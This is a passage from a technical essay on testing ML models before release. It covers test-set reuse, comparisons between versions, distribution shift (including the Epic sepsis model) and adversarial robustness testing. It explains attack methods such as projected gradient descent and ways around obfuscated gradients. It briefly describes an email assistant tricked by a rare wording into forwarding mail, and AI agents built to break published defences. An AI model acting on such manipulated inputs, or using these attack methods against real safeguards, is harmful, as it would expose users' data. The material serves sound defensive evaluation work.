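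These formulas guard against the worst a developer could do, and ordinary developers seem to overfit much less. Researchers who built new test sets for two heavily reused image benchmarks found accuracy drops of 3–15% and 11–14%, but according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), differences between the old and new images explain most of the drop. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a review of machine learning competitions that also found little overfitting. These results mostly concern people who saw a single score, however, and *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that with several criteria, the test set needed for safe reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Automatic search also overfits to a test set more than people do. *TAME* cites a prompt-improvement program that scored 5 to 20 points higher on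 the questions it had searched with than on new ones. The image benchmark results are therefore weak evidence of safety for a hospital that reports errors by age group, ward and diagnosis after every attempt.

### Comparing a candidate with the current model

A gate usually tests whether the candidate is better than the model in use, and it needs fewer cases if both models process the same ones. Suppose both models classify the same 2,000 patients, and the old one gets 1,800 right and the new one 1,820. If we treat 90% and 91% as independent scores, the one-point difference has a standard error of about 0.9 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose the models differ in correctness on only 100 patients, with the new one right on 60 and the old one on 40. If the models were equally good, each of these patients would be like a coin toss, and 60 or more heads in 100 tosses happens only 2.8%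 of the time. The other 1,900 patients cannot show which model is better, and leaving them out removes most of the noise.

Renggli and colleagues use the same fact to reduce labeling. If the new model changes at most 10% of predictions, then at 99.99% confidence and a one-point margin, they need 29,000 cases to test 32 versions when results are withheld and 67,000 when results are reported. Their general method would need about ten times as many. Only cases on which the two models disagree need labels, so they estimate 2,188 labels per new version. That estimate omits their correction for reusing the test set. With the correction, the same formula gives about 2,900 labels when results are withheld and 6,800 when they are reported.

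Miller gives a formula for planning such comparisons. Under plausible assumptions, a test needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. If a smaller test finds no significant difference, the candidate may still be worse than the old model. To show that the candidate is as good, the owner must name the largest acceptable drop and demonstrate that the true drop is smaller.

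Promoting a model on any observed lead is risky. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) examined a gate that did this in a system for detecting network intrusions and found that 23% of its promotions made things worse.

### Models whose answers vary between runs

The email assistant may refuse a request once and carry it out the next time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six configurations of coding agents (language models that edit software through tools) ten times each on the same 500 tasks, and warns that a reported rise from 31% to 33% may be due to chance. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), that study calculated that detecting a gain of two points takes about 9 runs and a gain of one point about 36, the same fourfold increase that Hoeffding's formula gives. *Engineering Reliable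 Coding Agents* (2026) reports a standard deviation above 1.5 points even with the randomness setting at zero, and attributes this variation to the computing infrastructure.

An average can also hide unreliable tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent attempted each task five times. It succeeded at least once on 24 tasks but every time on only 12 of them. One success is enough if a person picks the best of five drafts, but if an assistant must keep a file confidential every time someone asks for it, the owner needs to know the share of cases in which all the runs succeed. An assistant that succeeds 90% of the time on a given request will succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time.

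Repeated runs do not replace new cases. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and unlimited repetition cuts it by only two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Thirty runs of each of ten requests therefore give a good estimate for those ten, but they do not support the 1% limit that 300 different requests would.

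### Promoting a bad model and blocking a good one

Requiring the upper confidence bound, and not just the measured error, to fall below a limit makes a gate less likely to pass a bad version, but it can block good ones when the test set is small. Suppose the hospital applies this rule to its 5% limit for patients over 80, and has 300 of them in its test set. Eight errors give a bound of 4.8% and a pass, while nine give 5.2% and a failure. A version with a true error of 3%, well within the limit, would make nine or more errors and be blocked over half the time. With 3,000 such patients, the gate would allow about 130 errors, and the same version would make about 90, so it would almost always pass. With a small test set, the owner therefore has to choose between blocking more good versions and passing more bad ones, and a larger test set reduces both mistakes.

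ease.ml/ci returns "unknown" when the evidence is too weak to show whether a model meets a condition. The owner decides beforehand whether that counts as a pass or a failure. Counting it as a failure protects users from bad models but rejects more good ones. *PEAR* (2026), a system for improving industrial search engines, keeps an inconclusive candidate for further testing, which is better than either option when the owner has time to wait.

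Requiring a candidate to pass many tests also blocks good models. If a good model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests, it passes them all only 36% of the time. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how many tests are needed when they tend to make the same mistakes, as similar benchmarks do. In its example, a flawed model passes each test 30% of the time, and there are 100 flawed candidates for every good one. If models must pass every test, ensuring that 99% of those released are good takes 8 independent tests, but 74 if the correlation between the underlying scores is 0.3 and 5,182 if it is 0.5. Fewer than one good model in ten would pass all 5,182.

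These calculations come from a simple model. Pollanen's 12-test example assumes a correlation of 0.2 and a pool in which 2% of candidates are good, and 94% of the models that pass are good. The 2% figure suits a team choosing among hundreds of experimental versions, but a hospital that carefully builds one candidate starts with a higher chance that it is good. If half the candidates were good, the same formula would put the share of good models among those that pass above 99.8%, and the gate's main drawback would be that it blocked 38% of good models. Allowing a few failures can make sense when the tests are noisy measures of one quality, but not when each test checks a separate mandatory requirement, such as never writing to unapproved addresses.

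The amount of evidence to require depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a case where releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the evaluator initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, the evaluator needs 915 trials without a failure, about three times as many as the 95% rule requires.

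### Thresholds fixed in advance

These calculations all assume that the tester chose the threshold and the number of trials before seeing results. Suppose the tester plans 300 trials, sees one failure and extends the test to 473, where a single failure is allowed. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.5%. Further extensions would raise it more. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) requires the criterion, the sample size and the desired gain to be fixed before each comparison.

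Testers who want to stop early need a method designed for it. *PACE* (2026) treats the comparison of two models as a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes a fixed fraction of the current total on the new model each time exactly one of the two is right. If the new model is no better, the bets are fair or worse, and the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The tester can therefore check after every case and promote the model if the total reaches 20. Checking this often makes the test somewhat less sensitive. With a stake of one fifth, the earlier record of 60 wins and 40 losses would end at about 7.5 units. The candidate would fail unless the total had reached 20 earlier, even though it passed the test with a fixed number of cases.

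*Fail-closed conformal multiresolution error control for conservative three-dimensional dose remapping* (2026), a medical physics study of radiation dose calculations, gives an example of a fully specified gate. It locked seven conditions in advance, including exactly 400 valid test records and an upper 95% confidence limit of 2.5% on released results that broke the error tolerance. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, goes further and writes the acceptance tests before the feature they will judge, so that a system that proposes its own changes cannot pick an easier target. Soni acknowledges that his evidence comes from his own software and his own tests. The rule makes sense even without that evidence, because a team under pressure to release can nearly always find some threshold that its candidate has met.

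### Inputs that an attacker chooses

These bounds apply only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, however large the sample. An attacker looks for the inputs that fail. If one wording in a million makes the email assistant forward mail to a stranger, 300,000 random requests will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. Kaur argues formally that a test with no failures places no upper limit on failures in real use unless some assumption links the two, because the failures may all lie in a region that the test hardly ever samples and real use samples nearly all the time. Security testers therefore search for the worst input instead of averaging over typical ones.

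According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each based on the last reply, has completed one trial of an attack campaign, not a hundred, because the messages are not independent. If ten separate campaigns all fail, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that campaigns of that kind succeed less than 26% of the time. That limit would not apply to a more skilled attacker.

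## Tests for changed inputs

Even without an attacker, new cases usually soon stop resembling the test cases. In a hospital, for example, staff buy new laboratory machines, open wards and change treatments. Robustness tests estimate how well a model will work after ordinary changes like these.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data that engineers used to train and test a model and the data it meets in use. Let *X* stand for a patient's inputs and *Y* for the label, which here records whether the patient deteriorated within a day. The joint distribution P(*X*, *Y*) gives the probability of each combination of inputs and label, and it splits into factors in two ways:

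P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y*) × P(*X* | *Y*).

P(*Y* | *X*) is the chance that a patient with given readings deteriorates. P(*X* | *Y*) describes the readings among patients who deteriorate and among those who do not. Three kinds of shift are changes in different factors, and a fourth is a change in the mix of groups.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Hospital example | Measurable without new labels? |
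|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(*X*) | P(*Y* given *X*) | A nearby hospital closes and its older patients arrive | Yes, by comparing old and new inputs |
| Label | P(*Y*) | P(*X* given *Y*) | A winter outbreak ends and fewer patients deteriorate, but those who do have the same readings as before | Only by assuming that P(*X* given *Y*) is unchanged |
| Concept | P(*Y* given *X*) | Often P(*X*) | A new drug saves many patients whose readings used to precede a crisis | No |
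| Subpopulation | The share of each group | P(*X*, *Y*) within each group | Emergency admissions rise from 10% to 40% of patients | Yes, if the records show each patient's group |

Detecting covariate shift is easier than estimating its effect on the model's error. To estimate the effect, the tester weights each old, labelled record by P_new(*X*)/P_old(*X*), so that types of patients who have become more common count for more, and then recalculates the error. This works only if the old records include some patients of every kind now arriving.

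To test for subpopulation shift, the tester only needs the new share of each group. Suppose the hospital model's error is 3% for planned admissions and 9% for emergencies. If emergencies rise from 10% to 40% of admissions, the overall error rises from 3.6% to 5.4%, although the error within each group is unchanged.

Concept shift is harder to detect because the readings may look the same as before. The hospital has to wait for outcomes, and nurses who respond to the model's alarms change those outcomes. One practitioner interviewed by Shome and colleagues dealt with a similar problem at an internet business by tagging the traffic that no model served and retraining only on that traffic. A hospital could get such data only by withholding alarms from some patients, which would be hard to justify.

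These kinds of shift can overlap. If the model's inputs don't record pregnancy, a rise in the number of pregnant patients can change what a given blood pressure implies, so a subpopulation shift will look like a concept shift.

### When deterioration becomes rarer

Label shift can make most of a model's alarms wrong even though the model separates sick patients from well ones as reliably as before. Suppose the alarm has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it sounds for 80 of every 100 patients who deteriorate, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90 of every 100 who do not. The results then depend on prevalence, the share of patients who deteriorate:

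| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 200 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 40 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 30% |

Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not depend on prevalence, so a gate that checks only these would not detect this change, although nurses would notice that seven in ten alarms were now false. A gate for an alarm should therefore also limit the share of alarms that are false, calculated at the prevalence the hospital expects.

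If only the prevalence has changed, the hospital can estimate the new value before any outcomes arrive. The share of patients who trigger an alarm is

alarm rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

An alarm rate of 13.5% corresponds to a prevalence of (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 5%. The hospital can then correct the risk scores without retraining the model, by multiplying each patient's odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. That ratio is (5/95)/(20/80), about 0.21, so a score of 50% becomes about 17%. Both calculations will be wrong if something else, such as a faulty sensor, has lowered the alarm rate, so the result is worth checking against a small batch of new labels.

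### Five ways to test for shift

A test on a later period needs only dated records. Engineers train the model on admissions up to a chosen date, then compare its error on held-out patients from the same years with its error on patients admitted afterwards. The Toronto researchers divided their records this way. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) includes a stricter version for satellite images, which trains on images from 2002 to 2013, tests on images from 2016 to 2018, and scores the model by its accuracy in the worst region. The method can test only for changes that happened in the later period, however many patients that period includes.

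To test on unseen sites, engineers train on every hospital but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each hospital has been left out once. They should report the worst result and the spread as well as the average, because accuracy can fall sharply at a new hospital. Miller, Taori and colleagues examined a dataset in which models must detect tumour in tissue samples, and the test samples come from a hospital absent from the training data, where staff stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The method can still miss problems at a hospital unlike any that shared its records. An owner with only one hospital can leave out a ward or a make of laboratory machine instead.

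Testing a model on slices of the existing test data requires no new data. *The ML Test Score* recommends checking performance on each slice against both a fixed limit and the previous version. One of Shome and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on insurance claims, filtered test cases by policy level, amount claimed and disease to find those that the model handled unreliably. Slices can't show how the model performs on groups that the records don't identify. A model can also do well on two slices but badly on their overlap, such as patients over 80 with kidney disease. Small overlaps are subject to the sample-size limits discussed in the previous section.

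Testers can use synthetic corruptions to examine conditions that have not yet occurred. They damage the inputs of labelled held-out cases in a controlled way and measure the model's error at each level of damage. Image researchers add fog, blur or noise. For the hospital model, the tester might delete the lactate result from 10%, 30% and then 50% of records, or delay every laboratory value by two hours. The method assumes that the damage leaves the correct label unchanged, which is reasonable for a lost test result. It also assumes that the synthetic damage resembles real damage. Laboratories lose results in clusters, on busy nights or from one ward, so deleting them at random may make the model look safer than it is.

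Testers can also simulate drift from week to week. They draw a series of samples from held-out records, change the mix slightly from each sample to the next, and note the week in which the error or the number of alarms crosses its limit. For example, emergencies might make up 10% of the first sample and 40% of the twelfth. One of the practitioners who described such tests to Shome and colleagues also widened the area covered, from popular regions to a country and then a continent. Resampling uses only patients already in the records and tests only changes the tester has thought of. Several practitioners told the researchers that no test before release replaces a comparison on live users.

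### Models that tie on held-out data

Shift tests matter partly because models with equal held-out scores often behave differently after a shift, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. This problem, introduced earlier as underspecification, arises because arbitrary details, such as the random initial weights, determine which of many equally high-scoring models training produces.

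Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, and early data reveal only that difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and with β = 0.7 and *D* = 2, so both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But at the predicted peak, 30% of the population is infected in the first version and under 5% in the second. More data from those first weeks would not show which version is right.

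The same thing happens in large image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, changing only the random seed. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would typically be about 11 points apart. The researchers detected no correlation between a copy's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on corrupted ones, or between its results on different corruptions. A much larger network averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images and varied less there, but its standard deviation on images with altered contrast was still 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

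Medical models also varied. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier differed in their accuracy on particular skin types, although the researchers treat that result as exploratory because some of the variation could be due to chance.

Underspecification needs a different remedy from misleading data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model that fits such data well will probably use the ink, so the hospital has to change the data. With underspecification, one trained copy of a model may fail where another succeeds, so the hospital can train several, run the shift tests on each and keep the best. It should then confirm the choice on fresh records, as with any reused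 test set.

A shift-test result therefore applies only to the model version tested, not to the procedure that produced that version. If a team tests a model on the latest year of records, is satisfied with the result, and then retrains on all the records including that year, it promotes a model it has never tested for shift.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known check of a purchased model at a new site tested the sepsis model whose alerts rose as COVID-19 arrived. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

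*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

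The new hospital explains only part of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when clinicians intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and discarded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. The case therefore concerns the choice of label as much as changed inputs. A hospital that repeated Epic's test with Epic's labels might not have found a problem.

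The timing of the predictions mattered just as much. In a later Michigan study, reported by HealthITAnalytics, the model was right in 87% of cases when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and about 53% when they counted only those made before a blood culture was ordered. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024), the model seemed to pick up on tests and treatments that doctors order once they already suspect sepsis. A model's owner can test for this kind of reliance before release. D'Amour and colleagues did so for models that predict kidney injury. A blood test at an unusual hour often means that a doctor is worried, so they changed the recorded time of day in the test data.

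Performance also varied between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the sepsis model and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Epic's deterioration index, which does much the same job as the invented hospital model, performed almost as well in seven pooled studies as in Epic's own tests, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.80. However, its AUROC was 0.63 in one group of 500 COVID-19 patients.

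Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, based on a newer international definition of sepsis. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that this definition did not exist when the company developed the original. Hospitals can also adjust the new version to their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the old version at every site. All four systems had adjusted the model first, so the result does not show how it performs unadjusted. The new alerts may also have prompted some of the treatment that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

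The same alert threshold still caught different shares of sepsis cases at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Prevalence also affected how many alerts were correct. The false-alarm rate was 6% at Emory and 12% at Oregon Health & Science University, yet about a quarter of alerts were correct at both, because sepsis was nearly twice as common among Oregon's patients. With Oregon's prevalence, about 41% of Emory's alerts would have been correct.

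Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version as of August 2025.

### Whether ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

There is a serious argument that owners need fewer shift tests than this section suggests, because a model's accuracy on ordinary data often predicts its accuracy on shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary held-out data against its accuracy on shifted data. After they stretched both scales near 0% and 100%, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on a large photograph benchmark that researchers had rebuilt from scratch, and 98.4% on the satellite images. Changing the type of model, the amount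 of training data or the length of training changed a model's accuracy on both kinds of data but seldom moved it off the line.

Where such a line holds, a candidate that clearly beats the current model on held-out data will probably beat it after the shift too, so the owner could rank the two without a shift test. The owner would still need one to learn how accurate either model will be after the shift, since accuracy usually drops.

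The line does not always hold, as the tissue samples show. For photographs of wild animals from unfamiliar cameras, it explained 88% of the variation among models first trained on a large general image collection, but only 54% among models trained from scratch. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the relationship can reverse, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift. They showed that noisy data together with nuisance features, inputs that carry no information about the label, can be enough to cause this, and proved a lower bound on the error of a simple linear classifier after a shift under such conditions. Hospital records often have both problems, with wrongly recorded outcomes and hundreds of columns that have little to do with the patient's condition.

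Much of the apparent contradiction between the results of D'Amour and colleagues and those of Miller, Taori and colleagues comes from the range of models compared. Miller, Taori and colleagues included both poor and excellent models, and a strong trend is easy to see across such a wide range. D'Amour and colleagues compared copies with almost identical ordinary accuracy, which leaves hardly any trend to find. The models compared at a promotion gate are usually close in accuracy too. If the candidate leads the current model by half a point, the scatter around the trend line can easily be larger than that lead, even for a shift where the line fits well overall.

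Owners can partly check whether the line holds without new labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer on ordinary data and on shifted data. Across eight datasets, when agreement on shifted data closely tracked agreement on ordinary data, accuracy did too, with nearly the same slope. When agreement tracked poorly, so did accuracy. The hospital could train a dozen networks, run them on this month's unlabelled patients and check whether their agreement tracks their agreement on ordinary data. The link between agreement and accuracy was observed in neural networks and is not guaranteed, and many models for hospital tables are of other types. The hospital should therefore keep its shift tests, and rely on held-out accuracy alone only for shifts where it has already seen the line hold.

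### Reproducing shifts seen in production

All five tests depend on someone choosing the shift beforehand. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) proposes starting instead from shifts that monitoring has just detected. The paper points out that the same change in the inputs can have two different causes. If average lactate falls, the patients may be healthier. They may also be as sick as before, with the software filling in a normal value for missing results because the link to the laboratory has failed.

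Their method reproduces both kinds of change on older records whose outcomes are known. Suppose the laboratory link has failed for 40% of patients while emergency admissions have risen. The tester would

1. read the failure rate from the logs of the data pipeline;
2. remove lactate from 40% of the older records and fill the gaps as the live software does;
3. reweight those records to match the current patients, using only inputs that the fault did not touch, such as age and type of admission;
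4. run the model on the altered records and compare its outputs with the known outcomes.

The result estimates how well the model is working now, before the new outcomes arrive. Rerunning the test with lactate restored and nothing else changed shows how much improvement to expect from repairing the link.

Mistaking a data fault for a real change in behaviour can give a worse estimate of a model's performance than assuming nothing has changed. Leest and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct and runs from 0 to 1. When customers' behaviour had really changed, the estimate from reweighting alone was off by 0.01. When a simulated fault had set half the customers' activity to zero, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming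 no change.

Handling both sources together usually gave the best estimates. On twelve public datasets with simulated missing values, this approach estimated accuracy with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a standard reweighting method and 3.4 for assuming no change. However, assuming no change was slightly better for estimating the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing values.

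The researchers also followed the cancellation model through twelve weeks with five simulated faults, while the true outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, the largest visible change came from a fault that affected many customers' profiles, but repairing it would hardly have helped. A less conspicuous error in payment types mattered more. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply and the method missed it. The cancellation rate had nearly doubled, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

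Leest and colleagues tested the method on simulated faults, and in most experiments they assumed that the tester had already identified each one. Estimates became less accurate as more faults went unnoticed, and nobody has yet reported a trial in a live system. Although the method was designed for models already in use, a hospital could also apply it before promotion by running each candidate model under the conditions of the hospital's worst recent month. The method would not help with a new drug that changes which patients deteriorate, because reweighting data from past patients cannot reproduce outcomes that none of them had.

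## Tests with inputs altered by an attacker

New laboratory machines and winter outbreaks change a model's inputs incidentally, but an attacker changes them to make the model fail and can keep trying until something works. Security testers therefore search, within stated limits on the changes, for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the model err.

### Stating the threat model

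Before the search, the owner has to write down what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Suppose the company with the email assistant adds a phishing filter, a classifier that blocks messages designed to steal passwords. The attacker wants the filter to pass a phishing message. They can change the wording, the sender's address and the images, but the message must still persuade a person to click on the link. They don't have the model's weights, but they may be able to send trial messages to their own mailbox and see which arrive.

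In a white-box test the tester has the model's weights, while in a black-box test the tester sees only its outputs. White-box tests are stricter. They also prepare for leaks, since a filter that depends on a secret design can become unsafe as soon as a file leaks or an employee who knows the design leaves.

The threat model also defines *S*, the set of changes the attacker may make. Most research uses photographs and a simple *S*, in which no colour value may change by more than a limit ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, written 8/255. People hardly notice such a change. Researchers like this limit because it is easy to state and check, but attackers may not keep to it.

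### The worst case and the average case

Let *f* be the model, *x* an input, *y* its correct label and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The test looks for the change δ that solves

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) over all δ in *S*.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every δ in *S*. A test for distribution shift would instead average accuracy over the changes that happen in practice.

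An attacker can change a model's output far more than random noise of the same size can. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. A simple model might multiply each value (on a scale from 0 to 1) by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results to get a score. If random noise moves every value up or down by 8/255, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.017. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can push every value in the harmful direction, which moves the score by 0.96, about 55 times as far. A model can therefore pass every noise test in the previous section and still fail on an altered image that looks the same to a person.

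### Projected gradient descent

For a neural network the best direction changes from point to point, so the attack proceeds in small steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, although in this use it climbs the loss:

1. Start from the original input plus a small random change within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each input value, the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
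3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Return any value that has gone past the limit to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often 20 to 100 times. If the model still answers correctly, begin again from another random start.

In symbols, one round is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*))],

where Π is the projection. If a colour value starts at 100, the limit is 8 and the step is 2, four steps in the same direction take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, and the projection brings it back to 108.

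When PGD finds an altered input that the model gets wrong, anyone can confirm the failure by running that input through the model. When it finds none, either no such input exists or the search missed it. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower it.

### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

PGD can fail when the gradient is zero, because it then has no direction to follow. Many models for tabular hospital data are collections of decision trees, which apply yes-or-no rules such as "creatinine above 1.5". Their scores change in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD would never leave its starting point, and a careless tester would report near-perfect robustness, even if moving creatinine from 1.49 to 1.51 turned off the alarm.

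Designers of neural network defences produced the same effect, often without realising it, by rounding the inputs or adding randomness to the calculation. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues named the problem obfuscated gradients and showed how to get around it. The attacker can run the defence as it stands but substitute a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. The attacker can also attack a similar undefended model and try the resulting inputs on the defended one.

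Adaptive attacks are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that they are hard to do well, by breaking thirteen published defences, most of whose designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own and found no weakness. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They add that breaking a single defence is no longer enough for a publication, so attack papers tend to break eight, ten or thirteen at once.

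A few checks expose a weak attack. If the tester removes the limit on the changes, the attacker can replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero; if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. More steps should never make the attack less successful, and an attack that uses no gradients should not beat one that does. The tester also has to run the attack again on every candidate model. Teams often save the adversarial examples that fooled the last version and replay them on the next, which is a sensible check for old faults, but those examples were tailored to the old weights, and retraining will defeat many of them without making the model any safer.

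### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack is a common minimum test that combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically, a third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores, so it still works when gradients are useless. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In a large re-evaluation, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original publications had reported for almost every defence.

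The leaderboard RobustBench tests published models with AutoAttack. In 2026, the top model in its CIFAR-10 table, from 2024, classifies 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% under attacks that change pixel values by up to 8/255. An ordinarily trained network scores 94.78% and 0.0%. The best-known early defence, from 2018, scores 44.04% under attack, about 30 points below the 2024 model. Four published defences near the bottom of the table score less than 1.5% under attack.

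Even AutoAttack overestimates some defences. RobustBench therefore accepts results from adaptive attacks as well and lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has left. Three entries add a component to a model that has its own row in the table, so the effect of the component is easy to work out:

| Added component | Robust accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
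|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component seems to help by 1.0 to 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but leaves the model slightly worse than before under an attack adapted to it. In the first two rows, the adapted attack used the smooth approximation described above, and in the third it used images made to fool the original model. A gate that relied on AutoAttack alone would have promoted all three as improvements.

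Shortcuts in testing also raise the reported robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a reduced set of attacks on a quarter of the test images to save computing time, and reports accuracies about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's. The model's owner should therefore make an adaptive attack a mandatory part of the test and record who designed it, what they knew and how long they spent. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether a model scored "74% robust" because it is strong or because the tester stopped too early.

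### What robustness costs

Most models on the leaderboard get their robustness from adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly. This method can also change how much a model reveals about its training records, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The leading model's accuracy on ordinary inputs is 93.68%, only 1.1 points below the undefended network's 94.78%, but this gap understates the loss because the leading model is much larger and trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

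*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with better undefended reference models. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended model classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly, nearly six points more than the leading robust model. When a robust model could be paired with an undefended one of the same architecture, the average gap ranged from 4.0 points on the easiest of four benchmarks to 14.0 on the hardest. These averages include old and weak defences, so they overstate the accuracy lost by adding a new defence.

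Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. Suppose one image in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and assume the 99.5% model fails on every attacked image. Compared with that model, the leading robust model makes about 58 more mistakes per 1,000 ordinary images and prevents fewer than one successful attack. It is the better choice only if a successful attack does at least 79 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That may well be true for a filter that guards a bank's passwords, but it is not true for an application that sorts holiday photographs.

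### Automating the attacker

Adaptive attacks need skilled people, and an owner who releases a version every week cannot hire them for each release. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out these attacks instead. Each agent received a defence's paper and code and had to produce images that fooled the defended model. Scoring is simple because the tester only has to run the images through that model. Their benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research projects and 24 tidy versions written for a self-study course.

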